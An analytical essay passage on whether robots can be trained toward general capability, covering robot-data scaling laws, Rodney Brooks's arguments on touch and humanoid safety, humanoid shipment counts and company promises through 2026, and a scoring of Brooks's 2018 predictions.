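These results suggest a much smaller data gap. If an afternoon is four hours, each task took about eight hours of work, so 10,000 such tasks would take 80,000 hours. Using 37 times as many places to get nearly perfect scores would raise this to about three million hours, still far below 876 million. But these tasks were short and fairly easy, and each policy could do only one of them. A robot that had to choose among 10,000 skills and combine them might need much more data.

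Generalist's law for GEN-0 has a similar form:

L(D) = (D_c / D)^α

*L* is the error in predicting the next action in recordings kept out of training, *D* is the number of recorded action sequences, and D_c and α are fitted constants. If α were 0.1, ten times as much data would cut the error by about a fifth. The law held only for large enough models. A model with one billion weights stopped improving early, while models with six and seven billion kept improving.

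Prediction error is easy to measure because it requires no robot, but it can be a poor guide to whether a policy will succeed. A policy that passes a cup on the left when the demonstrator passed it on the right still succeeds, despite its large error. Closing the gripper a centimetre too soon produces only a small error but may make the robot drop the cup. Lin and colleagues found that prediction error often did not match performance on real robots.

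Other teams have found that prediction and real robots' success improve together. *Elucidating the Design Space of End-to-end Latent Representation Learning* (2026) compared five training sets of 200 to 3,000 hours. Each doubling of the data brought a similar drop in prediction error and a similar rise in real robots' success in new conditions. *A Pragmatic VLA Foundation Model* (2026) measured success directly on 25 tasks and found it still rising at 20,000 hours of training data. Three types of robot showed the same trend.

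World models may follow a more complicated law. *RoboJEPA* relates prediction error to computation, *C*:

L(C) = E + A·C^(α − γ ln C)

*E* is the error that remains however large the model gets, and γ lets the rate of improvement change with scale. After fitting this formula to models with up to 2 billion weights, the team predicted the errors of models with 4 and 8 billion. These predictions were two to three times as accurate as those from an ordinary power law. But the law describes prediction error, so it doesn't give the chance that a robot will complete a task.

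Generalist AI reports average success rates of 19% for a version without pre-training, 64% for GEN-0 and 99% for its next model, GEN-1, with about an hour of robot data per task. The tasks were servicing robot vacuum cleaners, folding boxes and packing phones. The increase from 19% to 64% is good evidence that pre-training on people's movements helps a robot. The increase from 64% to 99% is harder to interpret because the company also added reinforcement learning and other improvements. It says that GEN-1 did not reach 99% on every task it tried.

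### When more data stops helping

Some tasks need precision more than variety. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Precision*, trained simulated robot arms to put a peg in a hole and varied the clearance, *P*, in millimetres. The number of demonstrations needed for a given success rate, *N*, followed

log N = m / (P − c) + n

where *m*, *n* and *c* are fitted constants. As the clearance approaches *c*, the number of demonstrations grows without limit. For a 50% success rate, the published constants are m = 8.59, c = 2.35 and n = 7.62, which fit the paper's other results if the logarithm is to base 2. They give:

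| Clearance | Demonstrations needed |
|---|---|
| 10 mm | 430 |
| 5 mm | 1,900 |
| 4 mm | 7,300 |
| 3 mm | 1.9 million |

The last row goes beyond the tested range of 4 to 10 millimetres, but it shows why a company could collect data for years and still fail at assembly work.

Better equipment and better demonstrations lowered the limit. Without the camera on the robot's wrist, *c* rose from 2.35 to 3.85 millimetres. It fell to 1.27 when the demonstrations showed one direct movement instead of small corrections at the edge of the hole. The corrections had paired similar pictures with different actions, which made it harder for the policy to learn what to do. Xu and colleagues' result suggests that a robot that could feel the edge of the hole might need far fewer demonstrations, though they did not test touch sensors.

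### Brooks's case for touch

Touch is central to Brooks's argument in his September 2025 essay *Why Today's Humanoids Won't Learn Dexterity*. The hairless skin of a human hand has about 17,000 sensors that respond to light pressure, including about 1,000 in each fingertip. Some detect the faint vibrations of an object starting to slip. Other sensors, in the muscles and tendons, measure stretch and force.

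Brooks describes two videos from Roland Johansson's laboratory at Umeå University in Sweden. In the first, a woman takes a match from a box and lights it in seven seconds. In the second, an anaesthetic has numbed her fingertips. She fumbles with the box, fails to pick up a match that has fallen on the table, and takes about four times as long to light one.

A video of a hand shows how it moves but not how hard it presses. A full carton of milk and an empty one may look the same as someone lifts them, though the full one takes more force. This is why Brooks calls humanoid robots trained on video situated but not embodied. Teleoperation has a similar problem, because the operator usually feels little or nothing of what the robot touches.

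Brooks also notes that speech recognition succeeded after engineers split sound into frequency bands, image recognition after they used convolution on images, and language models after they divided text into tokens. He argues that nobody has found a similarly suitable form of input for touch, which people have never learned to record, send and replay as they do sound and pictures.

The experiment with the match supports a weaker conclusion than Brooks's title. The woman did light the match, using her eyes and the feeling left in the rest of her hand. Brooks told one reader that he was "not arguing about speed", so a slow success counts against his claim that robots without good touch cannot learn such tasks. She had also learned to light matches with normal fingertips, whereas a robot that had never had touch might learn to rely on other signals. Brooks replied to this last point that he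 objects only to training with ordinary cameras alone, and that other sensors might help. His better example is that people can reach into a bag without looking and find the right object by feel, which no amount of practice with a camera outside the bag would make possible.

Engineers can already record some kinds of touch. GelSight, a sensor from MIT, uses a camera behind a soft gel pad to photograph the dent an object makes. Networks designed for pictures can then process the photographs. In 2024 Meta trained a network called Sparsh on more than 460,000 touch images from sensors of this kind. At 30 images a second, that would be just over four hours of recording, so touch data is far scarcer than robot data in general. Brooks describes another MIT device, a glove with a robot hand fixed to it. The robot hand copies the movements of the wearer's fingers and records what it touches, while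 the wearer feels some of the force through the joints.

### What robots have done since

Robots trained mainly on pictures and movements have kept improving since Brooks wrote. *Xiaomi-Robotics-1* (2026) learned from more than 100,000 hours of recordings that people made with handheld grippers and cameras. After further training on an average of less than ten hours of data per task, it succeeded in 75% of attempts at four difficult tasks, compared with 40% for π0.5.

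In August 2026, Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* described a robot that could copy a new task after a single 3-to-12-second demonstration, without changing its weights. It succeeded in 59% of attempts on ten short tasks, such as opening a zip or taking money out of a wallet. With five minutes of data per task and ten small training steps, the rate rose to 83%. According to the Chinese news report *Gen1.5 模型带来重要进展* from 华尔街见闻, Ted Xiao, who had worked on Gemini Robotics, called it the best result so far on an ability that roboticists had pursued for years.

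These results make it unlikely that robots need a human-like sense of touch for every useful manual task. They are weaker evidence against Brooks's wider claim about human dexterity. Handheld grippers have two simple fingers, and GEN-1.5's tasks were short. Generalist also lists unspecified "other sensor" inputs, so GEN-1.5 may not depend on vision alone. A recording from a handheld gripper may contain no force data, but the person holding it could feel the object resist and adjust their grip, so touch shaped the movements the robot learned. A fair test would train the same robot hand on the same tasks with and without touch, including some where the camera can't see the object.

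### Where the data could come from

The main sources of data differ enormously in size:

| Source | Example | Years of continuous recording or experience |
|---|---|---|
| Teleoperation | π0's training data, 2024 | about 1 |
| Working robots | Ambi Robotics' parcel sorters, 2025 | 22 |
| Wearable devices | Generalist's collection, April 2026 | at least 57 |
| Simulation | OpenAI's cube-turning hand, 2019 | 13,000 |
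| Existing video | YouTube, by Goldberg's estimate | 35,000 |

The number of years means little by itself, since the simulated hand learned only to turn one cube.

**Teleoperation** records exactly what a robot should do, but every hour of data requires a robot and a person. According to the Y Combinator page of Sensei, a start-up that sells an alternative, companies typically employ 5 to 20 people to collect the data, and one set-up often costs $40,000 or more. At a wage of $10 an hour, the 15 million hours needed to match GPT-3 would cost $150 million, and 876 million hours almost $9 billion. These sums exclude the cost of the robots and assume that every hour is useful, but Potter believes only a fraction is.

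**Wearable devices** let people collect most of the data without a robot. *From folding boxes to fixing vacuums, GEN-1 robotics model hits 99% reliability* calls Generalist's devices "data hands"; they are pincers that record small movements and images. People can take the devices into homes and factories and work at close to normal speed. The model still has to adapt to a robot body that moves differently from a person's, but GEN-1 needed only about an hour of robot data per task to do this.

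**Video of people at work** is even cheaper to collect, because people can wear a camera while doing their normal jobs. *Teleoperation Data Is The Wrong Unit Of Scale for Physical AI* describes a collection of 100,000 hours from 14,228 factory workers. Goldberg doubts that such data will be accurate enough, because it is very hard to recover exact three-dimensional finger movements from a flat picture. Some projects avoid part of this problem by tracking the fingers during recording. *EgoDex* (2025), for example, contains 829 hours of video with the position of every finger joint.

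Nvidia's *EgoScale* (2026) is the best evidence that such video helps. The model learned from more than 20,000 hours of first-person video with estimated hand positions. It then learned from about 50 hours of human recordings made with cameras placed like the robot's, and about 4 hours of robot data, before training on particular tasks. With 1,000 hours of video, the robot completed 30% of its tasks on average, counting partial progress. With 20,000 hours, it completed 71%, according to *Dexterous Robotic Hands in the Foundation-Model Era* (2026). This is about nine or ten percentage points per doubling of the video. At that rate, about 170,000 hours would be enough to finish every task, though progress usually slows near 100%. The robot's hand was also similar to a human one, so a robot with a very different hand might gain less.

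*GigaWorld-Policy-0.6* (2026) isolated the effect of video better by keeping the amount of robot data fixed. Success on four real tasks rose at each step as the team increased the video from nothing to 7,831 hours. But in *UniWAM* (2026), adding human video to a small set of robot data made learning harder, perhaps because human and robot hands look and move so differently. Larger sets seemed to overcome this. The Carnegie Mellon Robotics Institute's *VideoManip Converts Videos of People and Objects Interacting Into Training Data* describes an attempt to use ordinary footage, without special cameras or sensors.

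**Simulation** produces the most data per hour. The humanoid company Figure obtained "years of simulated demonstrations in a few hours" when it trained a robot to walk, Understanding AI reports. Simulation works less well for hands, because friction and small changes in an object's shape are hard to measure and calculate. Goldberg points out that an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water. GEN-1.5 suggests a less demanding use for simulation. A demonstration made in a simulator could show the real robot which task to do, even though the model had no simulated data in its pre-training. The simulator didn't need perfect physics, because the model had already learned how real objects behave.

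**Working robots** collect data while they earn money. Goldberg co-founded Ambi Robotics, whose machines sorted more than 100 million parcels in four years and recorded 22 years of data. The company used the data to improve sorting and to teach its robots to stack parcels. Goldberg wants other companies to start the same way, using conventional engineering to make a robot reliable at one job and then letting it learn related ones. Companies could then collect the data needed to build a general-purpose robot before one exists.

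The drawback is a lack of variety. Handling another million parcels would teach a robot little about cooking, and Lin and colleagues' results suggest that new places and objects help much more than repetition. No one can yet calculate how quickly a working fleet would acquire new skills. *Teach and Grow* (2026) points out that existing scaling laws mostly describe training before a robot starts work, rather than a robot that keeps what it learns on one job and uses it on the next.

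## Humanoid robots: state plans, company promises and results, 2023 to 2026

A working fleet of robots could collect much of the data that robots lack, but somebody has to pay for them before they can do much. Since 2023, private investors and the Chinese state have done so. Much of the money has gone to *humanoids*, robots of roughly human shape, on the argument that homes, factories and tools already fit the human body. In September 2025 the American start-up Figure raised more than $1 billion at a valuation of $39 billion.

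### China's plans

Chinese officials want robots for the economy, and many of them also describe embodied AI as a path to general AI. CSET traces the policy up to October 2025 through these steps, among others:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | Beijing's city government names embodied intelligence as one of the new paths to explore in general AI |
| November 2023 | The industry ministry gives priority to a humanoid "brain" based on large AI models |
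| October 2024 | The National Library of Standards issues a guide to grading embodied intelligence, with general AI as its top grade, G5 |
| February 2025 | Beijing plans to deploy about 10,000 embodied robots and build an industry worth 100 billion yuan by 2027 |
| March 2025 | Premier Li Qiang includes embodied intelligence in the government's annual work report for the first time |
| October 2025 | The Communist Party's Central Committee selects it for faster development |

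The grading guide covers perception, cognition, decision-making, autonomy and generalization. It puts robots and general AI on a single scale by definition, so the scale is not evidence that better robots will eventually become general AI.

The scientists' reasons resemble the arguments for embodiment made elsewhere. Lu Cewu of Shanghai Jiao Tong University and Wang He of Peking University think large models' lack of physical interaction has become a bottleneck on the path to general AI. Zhang Bo of Tsinghua University points out that people learn and make decisions by interacting with the physical world as well as by thinking. Zhang Yaqin, also at Tsinghua, objects that language models waste computation, depend on tokens and do not truly understand the physical world. CSET adds the advantage that robots on a network can share what each has learned.

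Researchers differ on how much AI depends on embodiment. Tan Tieniu of the Chinese Academy of Sciences calls embodied intelligence "the only way" for AI to develop sustainably. Huang Tiejun, who founded the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, names three paths to general AI: models trained on large amounts of data, embodied models, and brain emulation. Wang Yequan and Sun Aixin write that embodied AI is either an essential path to general AI or part of its definition. If it is part of the definition, no experiment could show that general AI is possible without embodiment.

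None of these statements comes with new experimental evidence, and several come from people whose institutions benefit from the policy. CSET cautions that embodiment will not automatically lead to general AI, and that outsiders cannot easily tell how much of the research will do more than improve robots. Even if Chinese officials are wrong about embodiment leading to general AI, better robots would still be useful to them.

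### Promotion and warnings together

At a press conference on 28 August 2026, Li Chao, spokeswoman for China's planning agency, the National Development and Reform Commission, promoted the robot industry but warned local governments not to follow the trend blindly or all rush in at once. 祝 (2026), in *国家发改委谈机器人产业*, reports that the agency will set up training grounds and test bases, collect data from real robots, and support work on vision-language-action models and world models. Draft guidelines from the same year propose at least 100 important standards for humanoids by 2028.

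The agency had been blunter in November 2025, when it warned of a bubble, with more than 150 companies making very similar robots (Fortune, 2025). Li said then that new industries had long struggled with "balancing the speed of growth against the risk of bubbles", according to Capital Brief.

A Beijing newspaper commentary, 京报网's *“防止盲目跟风”，听懂国家发改委的屡屡提醒* (2026), explains the agency's concern. Some local governments had built industrial parks before they had any industry to put in them, while others wanted to assemble complete robots but avoided the harder work on core technology. The commentary compares this with earlier rushes into electric cars, batteries and solar panels. Those rushes produced gluts and thin profits but also made the products cheap, so a bubble in humanoids could waste a lot of money and still produce better robots. The warnings concern duplication and do not suggest that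 officials have lost faith in embodied AI.

### Who bought the robots

Nobody knows exactly how many humanoid robots companies have shipped. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Surge in China* (ChinaTechNews, 2026) compares three counts for the first half of 2026. *Humanoid Robot Shipments Jump 432%, China Has 95% Market Share* (Koetsier, 2026) gives a fourth, and *China's humanoid robot shipments top 40,000 in H1 amid factory push* (廖, 2026) gives a fifth.

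| Who counted | Humanoids shipped, January to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| Smart Analytics Global | 19,100 |
| Counterpoint Research | more than 22,000 |
| IDC | nearly 25,000 |
| Humanoid Robot Scene Application Alliance (Chinese makers only) | more than 30,000 |
| A Chinese national industry group (China only) | more than 40,000 |

A robot can be built, shipped and sold at different times, which may explain some of the differences but cannot alone explain a twofold one. The Chinese company Unitree built 5,716 humanoids in 2025, shipped 5,511 and booked sales of 5,215, all within 10% of each other. Perhaps some counts include robots on wheels and others do not.

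All the counts show rapid growth, which surprised forecasters. In mid-2026, Morgan Stanley raised its forecast of China's humanoid robot shipments for the year from 28,000 to 50,000, according to *China humanoid robot commercialization accelerates, shipments to reach 50,000 in 2026* (Liao, 2026).

Most of these robots are used for entertainment, research, education or data collection rather than factory or household work. 杨 (2026), in *Counterpoint：2026 年上半年全球人形机器人出货量同比增长近 300%，商用落地持续提速*, reports that these uses accounted for more than 60% of Counterpoint's total. Another 19% went to jobs such as guiding visitors and customers, 13% to manufacturing and 5% to logistics. Manufacturing and logistics together would account for about 4,000 of the 22,000 robots. IDC's figures are similar, with 69% going to research and education, performances, and government data-collection centres.

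Unitree has made a profit selling robots to laboratories and performers. Such sales may also help research towards general AI, even if the robots never do productive work. But they don't show that a company can replace a worker with a humanoid. Some of the demand also comes from the state, which pays for data centres to help the industry grow. *具身智能，卡在哪*, a Chinese commentary from 钛媒体, says that most of the data from these research, display and data-collection robots never gets back to the manufacturers. That makes it less likely that every robot sold will help train later ones.

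Productive work has begun on a smaller scale. AgiBot, which shipped the most humanoids in Counterpoint's count, has groups of robots on production lines for consumer electronics and car parts. In March 2026 another Chinese company, Galbot, announced that its robot had passed acceptance on a line at the battery maker CATL. The robot has two arms but moves on wheels, as Brooks expected many future "humanoids" to do. UBTECH, in Shenzhen, has used robots to handle, sort and inspect parts on trial lines.

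### Dated promises

The best-known companies have promised much more than this:

| Company | Promise | Record by December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla | Several thousand Optimus robots doing useful work in its own factories by the end of 2025, and deliveries to other companies in the second half of 2026 | No significant factory work by January 2026. Production has begun, and Tesla now expects outside deliveries around the end of 2027 |
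| Figure | A path to 100,000 robots within four years (early 2025), and humanoids working unsupervised for days in unfamiliar homes during 2026 | About 1,250 hours of work at a BMW factory. Success in 56% of household trials |
| Nvidia | Wide use of humanoids in factories in less than five years (March 2025) | Not yet due. Manufacturing took about 13% of shipments in early 2026 |
| Unitree | A "ChatGPT moment" for robots in 2026 or 2027 (November 2025) | Not reached. In October 2026 its founder said it might come within one or two years |

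**Tesla.** Elon Musk made the promises about Optimus in January 2025. A year later he said the robot was still at the research stage and did no significant work in Tesla's factories. In October 2026 Tesla announced that its factory in Fremont, California, had made its first production-quality robots. *特斯拉透露Optimus时间表* (胡, 2026) reports that Musk expects to need at least another year to reach 20,000 robots a week, or about a million a year.

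易 (2026) reports in *Optimus开始生产，马斯克却给人形机器人降温了* that Tesla gave no figures for Optimus's output, orders or revenue. Musk said the robot's AI, reliability and working life all needed improvement, and Tesla's managers called the hand the most difficult piece of hardware. The company plans to build 10,000 to 20,000 robots just to practise tasks in what it calls the Optimus Academy. Even 10,000 robots could record far more data in a year than any existing collection holds. The plan directly addresses the shortage of data, but it also confirms that the robots are not yet ready for customers.

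**Figure** has published more detail than most companies. From late 2024 its robots spent about eleven months at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina, placing sheet-metal parts in a fixture for welding. Figure counted more than 90,000 parts in 1,250 hours, or about 72 an hour. This was real work on a production line, but it was only one task, and the hours amount to roughly eight months of one person's full-time job. By comparison, one Sawyer, a stationary one-armed factory robot with no legs sold by Brooks's former company Rethink Robotics, had run for 35,236 hours when its owner shut it down in 2025.

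In September 2026 Figure tested its robots in 30 unfamiliar homes around San Francisco. They completed 56% of 420 trials, with success rates of 67% for making a bed, 62% for folding towels and 40% for tidying a living room. According to 钛媒体, the company chose the tasks, found the homes and counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole job. This scoring rule is stricter than the partial credit common in robot research. Still, at a 56% success rate per job, a robot would complete ten jobs in a row only about 0.3% of the time, far below the reliability needed for days of unsupervised work.

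Nvidia mainly sells the chips and software that robots use, so it profits from the boom whichever robot maker succeeds. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in March 2025 that humanoid robots were less than five years away from wide use in factories. That forecast may still come true.

**Unitree** founder Wang Xingxing defined the "ChatGPT moment" for robots as the point when a robot can do about 80% of tasks in 80% of unfamiliar places. In November 2025 he expected it in 2026 or 2027, and said progress depended partly on luck. In October 2026 he said it might come within a year or two, because he expected OpenAI to release GPT-7 in 2027 and thought it might solve the problem outright.

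Current results only partly support that idea. In a test called RoboCurve, GPT-6 Astra succeeded in up to 95% of simple grasps but in only 10% of insertions that needed millimetre precision. A better general model may choose better actions but still fail when the parts touch.

More robot data helps too. When AgiBot increased its data from 300 to 30,000 hours, average success on 100 simple tasks not included in training rose from 17.1% to 44.1%, or 13.5 percentage points for each tenfold increase. If the trend continued, reaching 80% would take about 14 million hours. Two results are a weak basis for a trend, but 钛媒体 cites an industry estimate of the same order of magnitude, at least 10 million hours, compared with the roughly half a million hours of good data that exist.

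### From a demonstration to a product

A company can film a robot until it succeeds once, but a customer also sees every failure. If each step of a job succeeds 99% of the time and one failure ruins the job, the chance of completing 100 steps is

0.99¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37, or 37%.

At 99.9% per step, the chance rises to 90%.

*What “Safe Robot” Means* (Rachman, Lemon and Brady, 2026) gives a similar example. A robot that makes 10,000 movements a day and gets 99% of them right makes 100 mistakes. If a person needed three minutes to correct each one, the corrections would take five hours a day, and the robot would save little labour. If the robot got 99.9% right, they would take half an hour.

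This calculation changes if a robot can recover from mistakes. Suppose it notices every failed step and tries again once, with the same 99% chance of success. Only one step in 10,000 then fails for good, and the robot completes 99% of its 100-step jobs. Reliability therefore also depends on the job, since a robot can often refold a towel but can't try again with a glass it has dropped.

Brooks (2025), in *Getting Robots Deployed at Scale; Robot Demo Videos are Not Sufficient*, estimates that a robot technology needs at least ten years after its first laboratory demonstration to reach 99.9% reliability at low cost, and ten more for each further nine, such as going from 99.9% to 99.99%. Each further nine cuts failures by a factor of ten, so his rule implies that failures halve about every three years. This is a rule of thumb from a long career, and learned policies may improve faster. Physical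 Intelligence roughly halved its robots' failures on hard tasks through practice in 2025. Halving failures every year would add a nine in little more than three years, but each halving may be harder than the last because the remaining failures are rarer and stranger.

A robot's speed matters as much as whether it succeeds at a task. In early 2026 UBTECH put its factory humanoid at 30% to 50% of a person's productivity, and only on some tasks. The company's 2025 results work out to about 760,000 yuan per full-size humanoid, including services. If a robot does 40% of a person's work, a factory needs 2.5 robots, costing 1.9 million yuan, to replace one worker. At a wage of 100,000 yuan a year, the factory would recover that cost in 19 years on one shift a day, or a little over six years on three shifts, excluding repairs. Cheaper or faster robots would quickly shorten these times, so the calculation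 applies only to current machines.

Viewers also can't always tell whether a person is controlling a robot. At a Tesla event in October 2024, people remotely helped the Optimus robots that served drinks and talked to guests. When the start-up 1X began taking orders for its household robot Neo a year later, it planned to have remote operators guide the robot through chores it had not learned. Remote operation can be a sensible way to start a service and collect data, but it demonstrates the abilities of the robot's body rather than its policy. Few companies publish how often people intervene. TMTPost (钛媒体) similarly criticizes Unitree for not disclosing the customers, running hours or success rates of its factory trials.

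### Why a falling robot is dangerous

A person's tendons store energy and return it at the next step, so human walking is springy and needs little effort. Most current humanoids are stiff. Brooks explains that when one starts to lose its balance, strong motors put a lot of energy into the legs to correct it. If the correction works, the legs push against the ground and get rid of the energy within a few hundred milliseconds. If it fails, the hard metal legs swing freely and may hit whatever is nearby.

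Small robots are a poor guide to this danger. A robot twice as large in every direction has 2³ = 8 times the mass, so moving its limbs at the same speed takes eight times the energy. Its centre of mass also falls twice as far, so a fall releases sixteen times the energy. Brooks advises people to stay at least three metres away from a full-size walking humanoid. He doesn't expect humanoids to be certified to work among people until someone builds a safer kind of walking machine.

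Industrial robots normally have a red emergency-stop button that cuts power to the motors, but on a humanoid this can make matters worse. A robot arm bolted to the floor stops or sags when it loses power, whereas a humanoid needs its motors to stay balanced and may fall on the person who pressed the button. Rethink's robots had a circuit that used the current from the moving motors to brake the arms, which kept them from falling quickly. Locking the joints of a walking robot would not be enough, because it could still topple if it were in the middle of a step. It could be programmed to crouch before switching off, but that relies on the computer and motors, either of which may have caused the emergency.

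Robots fall less than they used to. In a discussion published by AIhub (2026), the roboticist Joydeep Biswas credits better hardware and walking policies trained in simulation, and says that teams at the RoboCup robot football competition no longer need people to follow their humanoids around. Putting more robots to work could offset this progress. If robots fell once every 1,000 hours, 10,000 robots each working 2,000 hours a year would fall 20,000 times a year.

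1X responded by making Neo light, at about 30 kilograms, and giving it a soft covering. Agility Robotics has kept its humanoid Digit, which moves boxes in warehouses, in areas separate from people. Brooks accepts that light robots are safer, but points out that they cannot carry much or hold up an elderly person, one of the main jobs supporters want humanoids to do. In November 2025 Figure's former head of product safety sued the company, alleging that it had fired him after he warned that its robots could fracture a human skull. Figure denied the allegations and said it had fired him for poor performance.

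### Brooks's list, a year later

In January 2026 Brooks listed twelve things that people must accept if they believe the promises of many humanoid companies. Ten describe what the robots could not do or had not shown:

| Brooks's objection | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| They have shown no practical work | No longer true. Some do narrow factory and warehouse jobs |
| They grasp too slowly to be useful | Still largely true |
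| They have not shown human-like handling of unseen or several small objects, or use of the body to help the hands | Partly answered. In January 2026 Figure showed a robot picking out single pills and closing a drawer with its hip |
| People teleoperate every live demonstration of handling | Unclear, because companies rarely publish the details |
| Every plan for customers' homes relies on teleoperation | Weaker. Figure has tested a learned policy in 30 homes |
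| They are unsafe to stand near when walking | Still true of full-size robots |
| They cannot get up after a fall | Untrue of some, including Unitree's small G1 |
| Their batteries last minutes | Untrue by makers' figures, which range from about two hours for the G1 to five for Figure's latest robot |
| They cannot recharge themselves | Untrue of some. UBTECH's Walker S2 changes its own battery |
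| They cannot physically support an elderly person | Still true |

Brooks overstated his case on recharging, batteries and getting up, because companies had already demonstrated all three in 2025. His case was stronger on hands and on safety near people, where progress has been slower. A household robot also needs these abilities most.

Chief executives said their robots would do most or all of what people can do within a few years, and one predicted that humanoids would be in 10% of American homes by 2030, which would take about 13 million robots. Rachman and colleagues cite a projection of 82,000 shipments worldwide in 2026. If shipments then tripled every year, companies would ship about 10 million robots in total by the end of 2030, too few even if every one went to an American home. Shipments have recently grown faster than that, from about 2,500 in 2024, but laboratories and event organisers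 bought many of those robots, and families will want robots that can do household chores.

Some people who build humanoids agree that the field is overhyped. Brooks quotes a Wall Street Journal report from December 2025 in which Kaan Dogrusoz, chief executive of Weave Robotics, said humanoids were "not yet well defined products". Dogrusoz thought the idea was right but the technology was not ready, and compared humanoids to the Newton, Apple's failed handheld computer of the 1990s. Pras Velagapudi, Agility's chief technology officer, said his company was still working out how to make a humanoid that does useful work. Biswas, who works on humanoids, told AIhub that they are rarely the best solution today. A robot on wheels, for example, has a stable base and needs much simpler planning to move a block from one place to another.

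Others have become more optimistic as the technology has improved. Jie Tan, a director of robotics at Google DeepMind, said recently that three years ago he would probably not have expected robots in daily life in his lifetime, and that two years ago he would have said perhaps ten years. He now expects them in five to ten years.

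## How cautious forecasts have fared, 2017 to 2026

Tan's forecast for everyday robots moved decades earlier over three years. Many older forecasts slipped to later dates instead, and Brooks thinks people could learn to recognise why. On 1 January 2018 he published his own dated predictions to counter what he called "irrational exuberance" (quoted by Wladawsky-Berger). He has promised to score them every year until 2050, so anyone can check how accurate his cautious forecasts have been.

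### Why people expect too much

*The Seven Deadly Sins of Predicting the Future of AI* (Brooks, 2017) lists seven mistakes. People overestimate a technology in the short run and underestimate it in the long run. They assume that a future machine will have no limits, as if it were magic. They see one good performance and assume general competence. They use words such as "learn" that cover many different abilities. They expect exponential growth to continue forever, imagine a new invention arriving in an otherwise unchanged world, and forget how long it takes to put a technology to use.

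The mistake about competence matters most for general AI. A person who can say that a photograph shows people playing frisbee can also say what shape a frisbee is and whether anyone could eat it. In 2017 some networks could write the caption but could not answer the questions, so anyone who judged them by the caption would have greatly overestimated their abilities. Today's models can do both, which shows that models may gain a missing competence sooner than a sceptic expects.

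Geoffrey Hinton made the same mistake in 2016, when he said hospitals should stop training radiologists because networks would read scans better than people within five years, or perhaps ten. Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's work, and *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do* (Bolt, 2026) reports that Hinton has since admitted he was wrong about jobs.

In *Parallels between Generative AI and Humanoid Robots*, Brooks argued in May 2025 that fluent language makes people overrate chatbots and a human shape makes them overrate robots. Such mistakes affect where money goes. Big companies were spending tens of billions of dollars on each, and universities could not afford to compete. When people are later disappointed, useful research can lose support too, as it did in Britain after the Lighthill report.

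In August 2026 Brooks, in *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment*, separated four processes that he thinks people confuse:

| Process | Brooks's estimate | One of his examples |
|---|---|---|
| Turning a new idea into a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes much longer | About sixty years of research on neural networks before today's language models |
| Hype | Months | Hardly any advertisements for "AI agents" on San Francisco's buses in mid-2025, and a great many a year later |
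| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | A car drove itself near Munich by 1987. Waymo now has a licence for about 4,000 vehicles in San Francisco |
| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of large-scale use | Electricity in homes, shipping containers |

In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) argue that AI will change the economy over decades because organisations are slow to adopt new tools. People expect products to spread faster than this, at the speed of laboratory improvements, which may come every six months once an idea works.

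A reader asked Brooks whether these periods were getting shorter. He replied that the reader was making the "this time is different" mistake, as people had in all his examples. This answer is weak because Brooks chose his examples after he knew how long each had taken, so they cannot show that technologies aren't spreading faster now. To settle the question, someone would have to list new technologies before their success was known and then time how long each took to spread.

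In *Does until it doesn’t and doesn’t until it does*, an essay from 8 November 2026, Brooks argues for caution on different grounds, using the history of steam. From 1712 steam engines pumped water out of coal mines. More than fifty years later a separate condenser made them efficient enough to run factories, and further improvements led to railways, ocean-going steamships and, in 1884, the turbine that still generates much of the world's electricity. Steam then stopped being useful for new problems. Petrol engines replaced it in cars, and it never suited aircraft. Brooks expects neural networks and reinforcement learning to reach a similar limit. Since replacements take decades to mature, he wants researchers to work on them now.

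This comparison with steam is a good reason to spread research money around, but it is hardly a forecast, because Brooks says nobody knows when the limit will come. People kept solving new problems with steam for nearly two hundred years, and neural networks are only 83 years old, dating from the first model neurons in 1943. Someone could accept the comparison and still expect neural networks to produce general AI before they reach their limit.

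### The 2018 predictions

Brooks gave most of his predictions a "no earlier than" date, and some a "by" date as well. In July 2026, he updated the record in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* and scored several predictions early. The verdicts below sometimes differ from his.

| Prediction | Date | What has happened | Verdict in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A robot that can get around almost any US home, including steps and clutter | Demonstration no earlier than 2026, expensive product 2030, affordable product 2035 | Brooks knew of no demonstration by July 2026. Figure's tests in 30 homes measured chores, not stairs | Right about the demonstration. Products not yet due |
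| Dexterous robot hands generally available | No earlier than 2030, by 2040 | Suction grippers have improved a lot, jointed hands much less | Not yet due |
| A robot that helps elderly people with several physical tasks, such as washing and getting out of bed | No earlier than 2028 | A few laboratories have demonstrated single tasks | Almost certainly right |
| A robot that carries a parcel from the van to inside the front door | Demonstration no earlier than 2025, deployment 2028 | Robots have carried parcels to doorsteps in trials | Right about the demonstration, and probably about deployment |
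| A driverless taxi that picks up and drops off anywhere in part of a major US city | No earlier than 2032 | Waymo offered something very similar in San Francisco by the end of 2024 | Wrong, unless remote human help disqualifies it |
| Driverless taxis in 50 of the 100 biggest US cities | No earlier than 2028 | Waymo served five cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026 | Almost certainly right |
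| A conversational agent with long-term context and no obvious repeated patterns | Demonstration no earlier than 2023, product in 2025 | Chatbots converse well and can look up earlier conversations, but do not learn continuously from them | Partly right |
| Press stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | MIT Technology Review suggested in January 2019 that it might be ending | Right about the press, but the era continued |
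| A "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning | No earlier than 2023, by 2027 | Language models became the next big thing in 2023, but they are deep learning | Right about the date, wrong about the substance |

Brooks counts the last prediction as a success and admits that he had no idea the next big thing would be language models. But in 2018 he expected researchers to move "beyond" deep learning, and instead they built much larger networks.

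Brooks's predictions about the physical world look much better, especially compared with other people's forecasts. He keeps a list of twenty predictions about self-driving cars that executives had made by 2017. Eighteen were due by the end of 2025, and none had come true. He also predicted that electric cars would not reach 30% of US sales before 2027, and some people called him a pessimist. In 2025 the share was below 8.5%.

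### How fair is the scoring?

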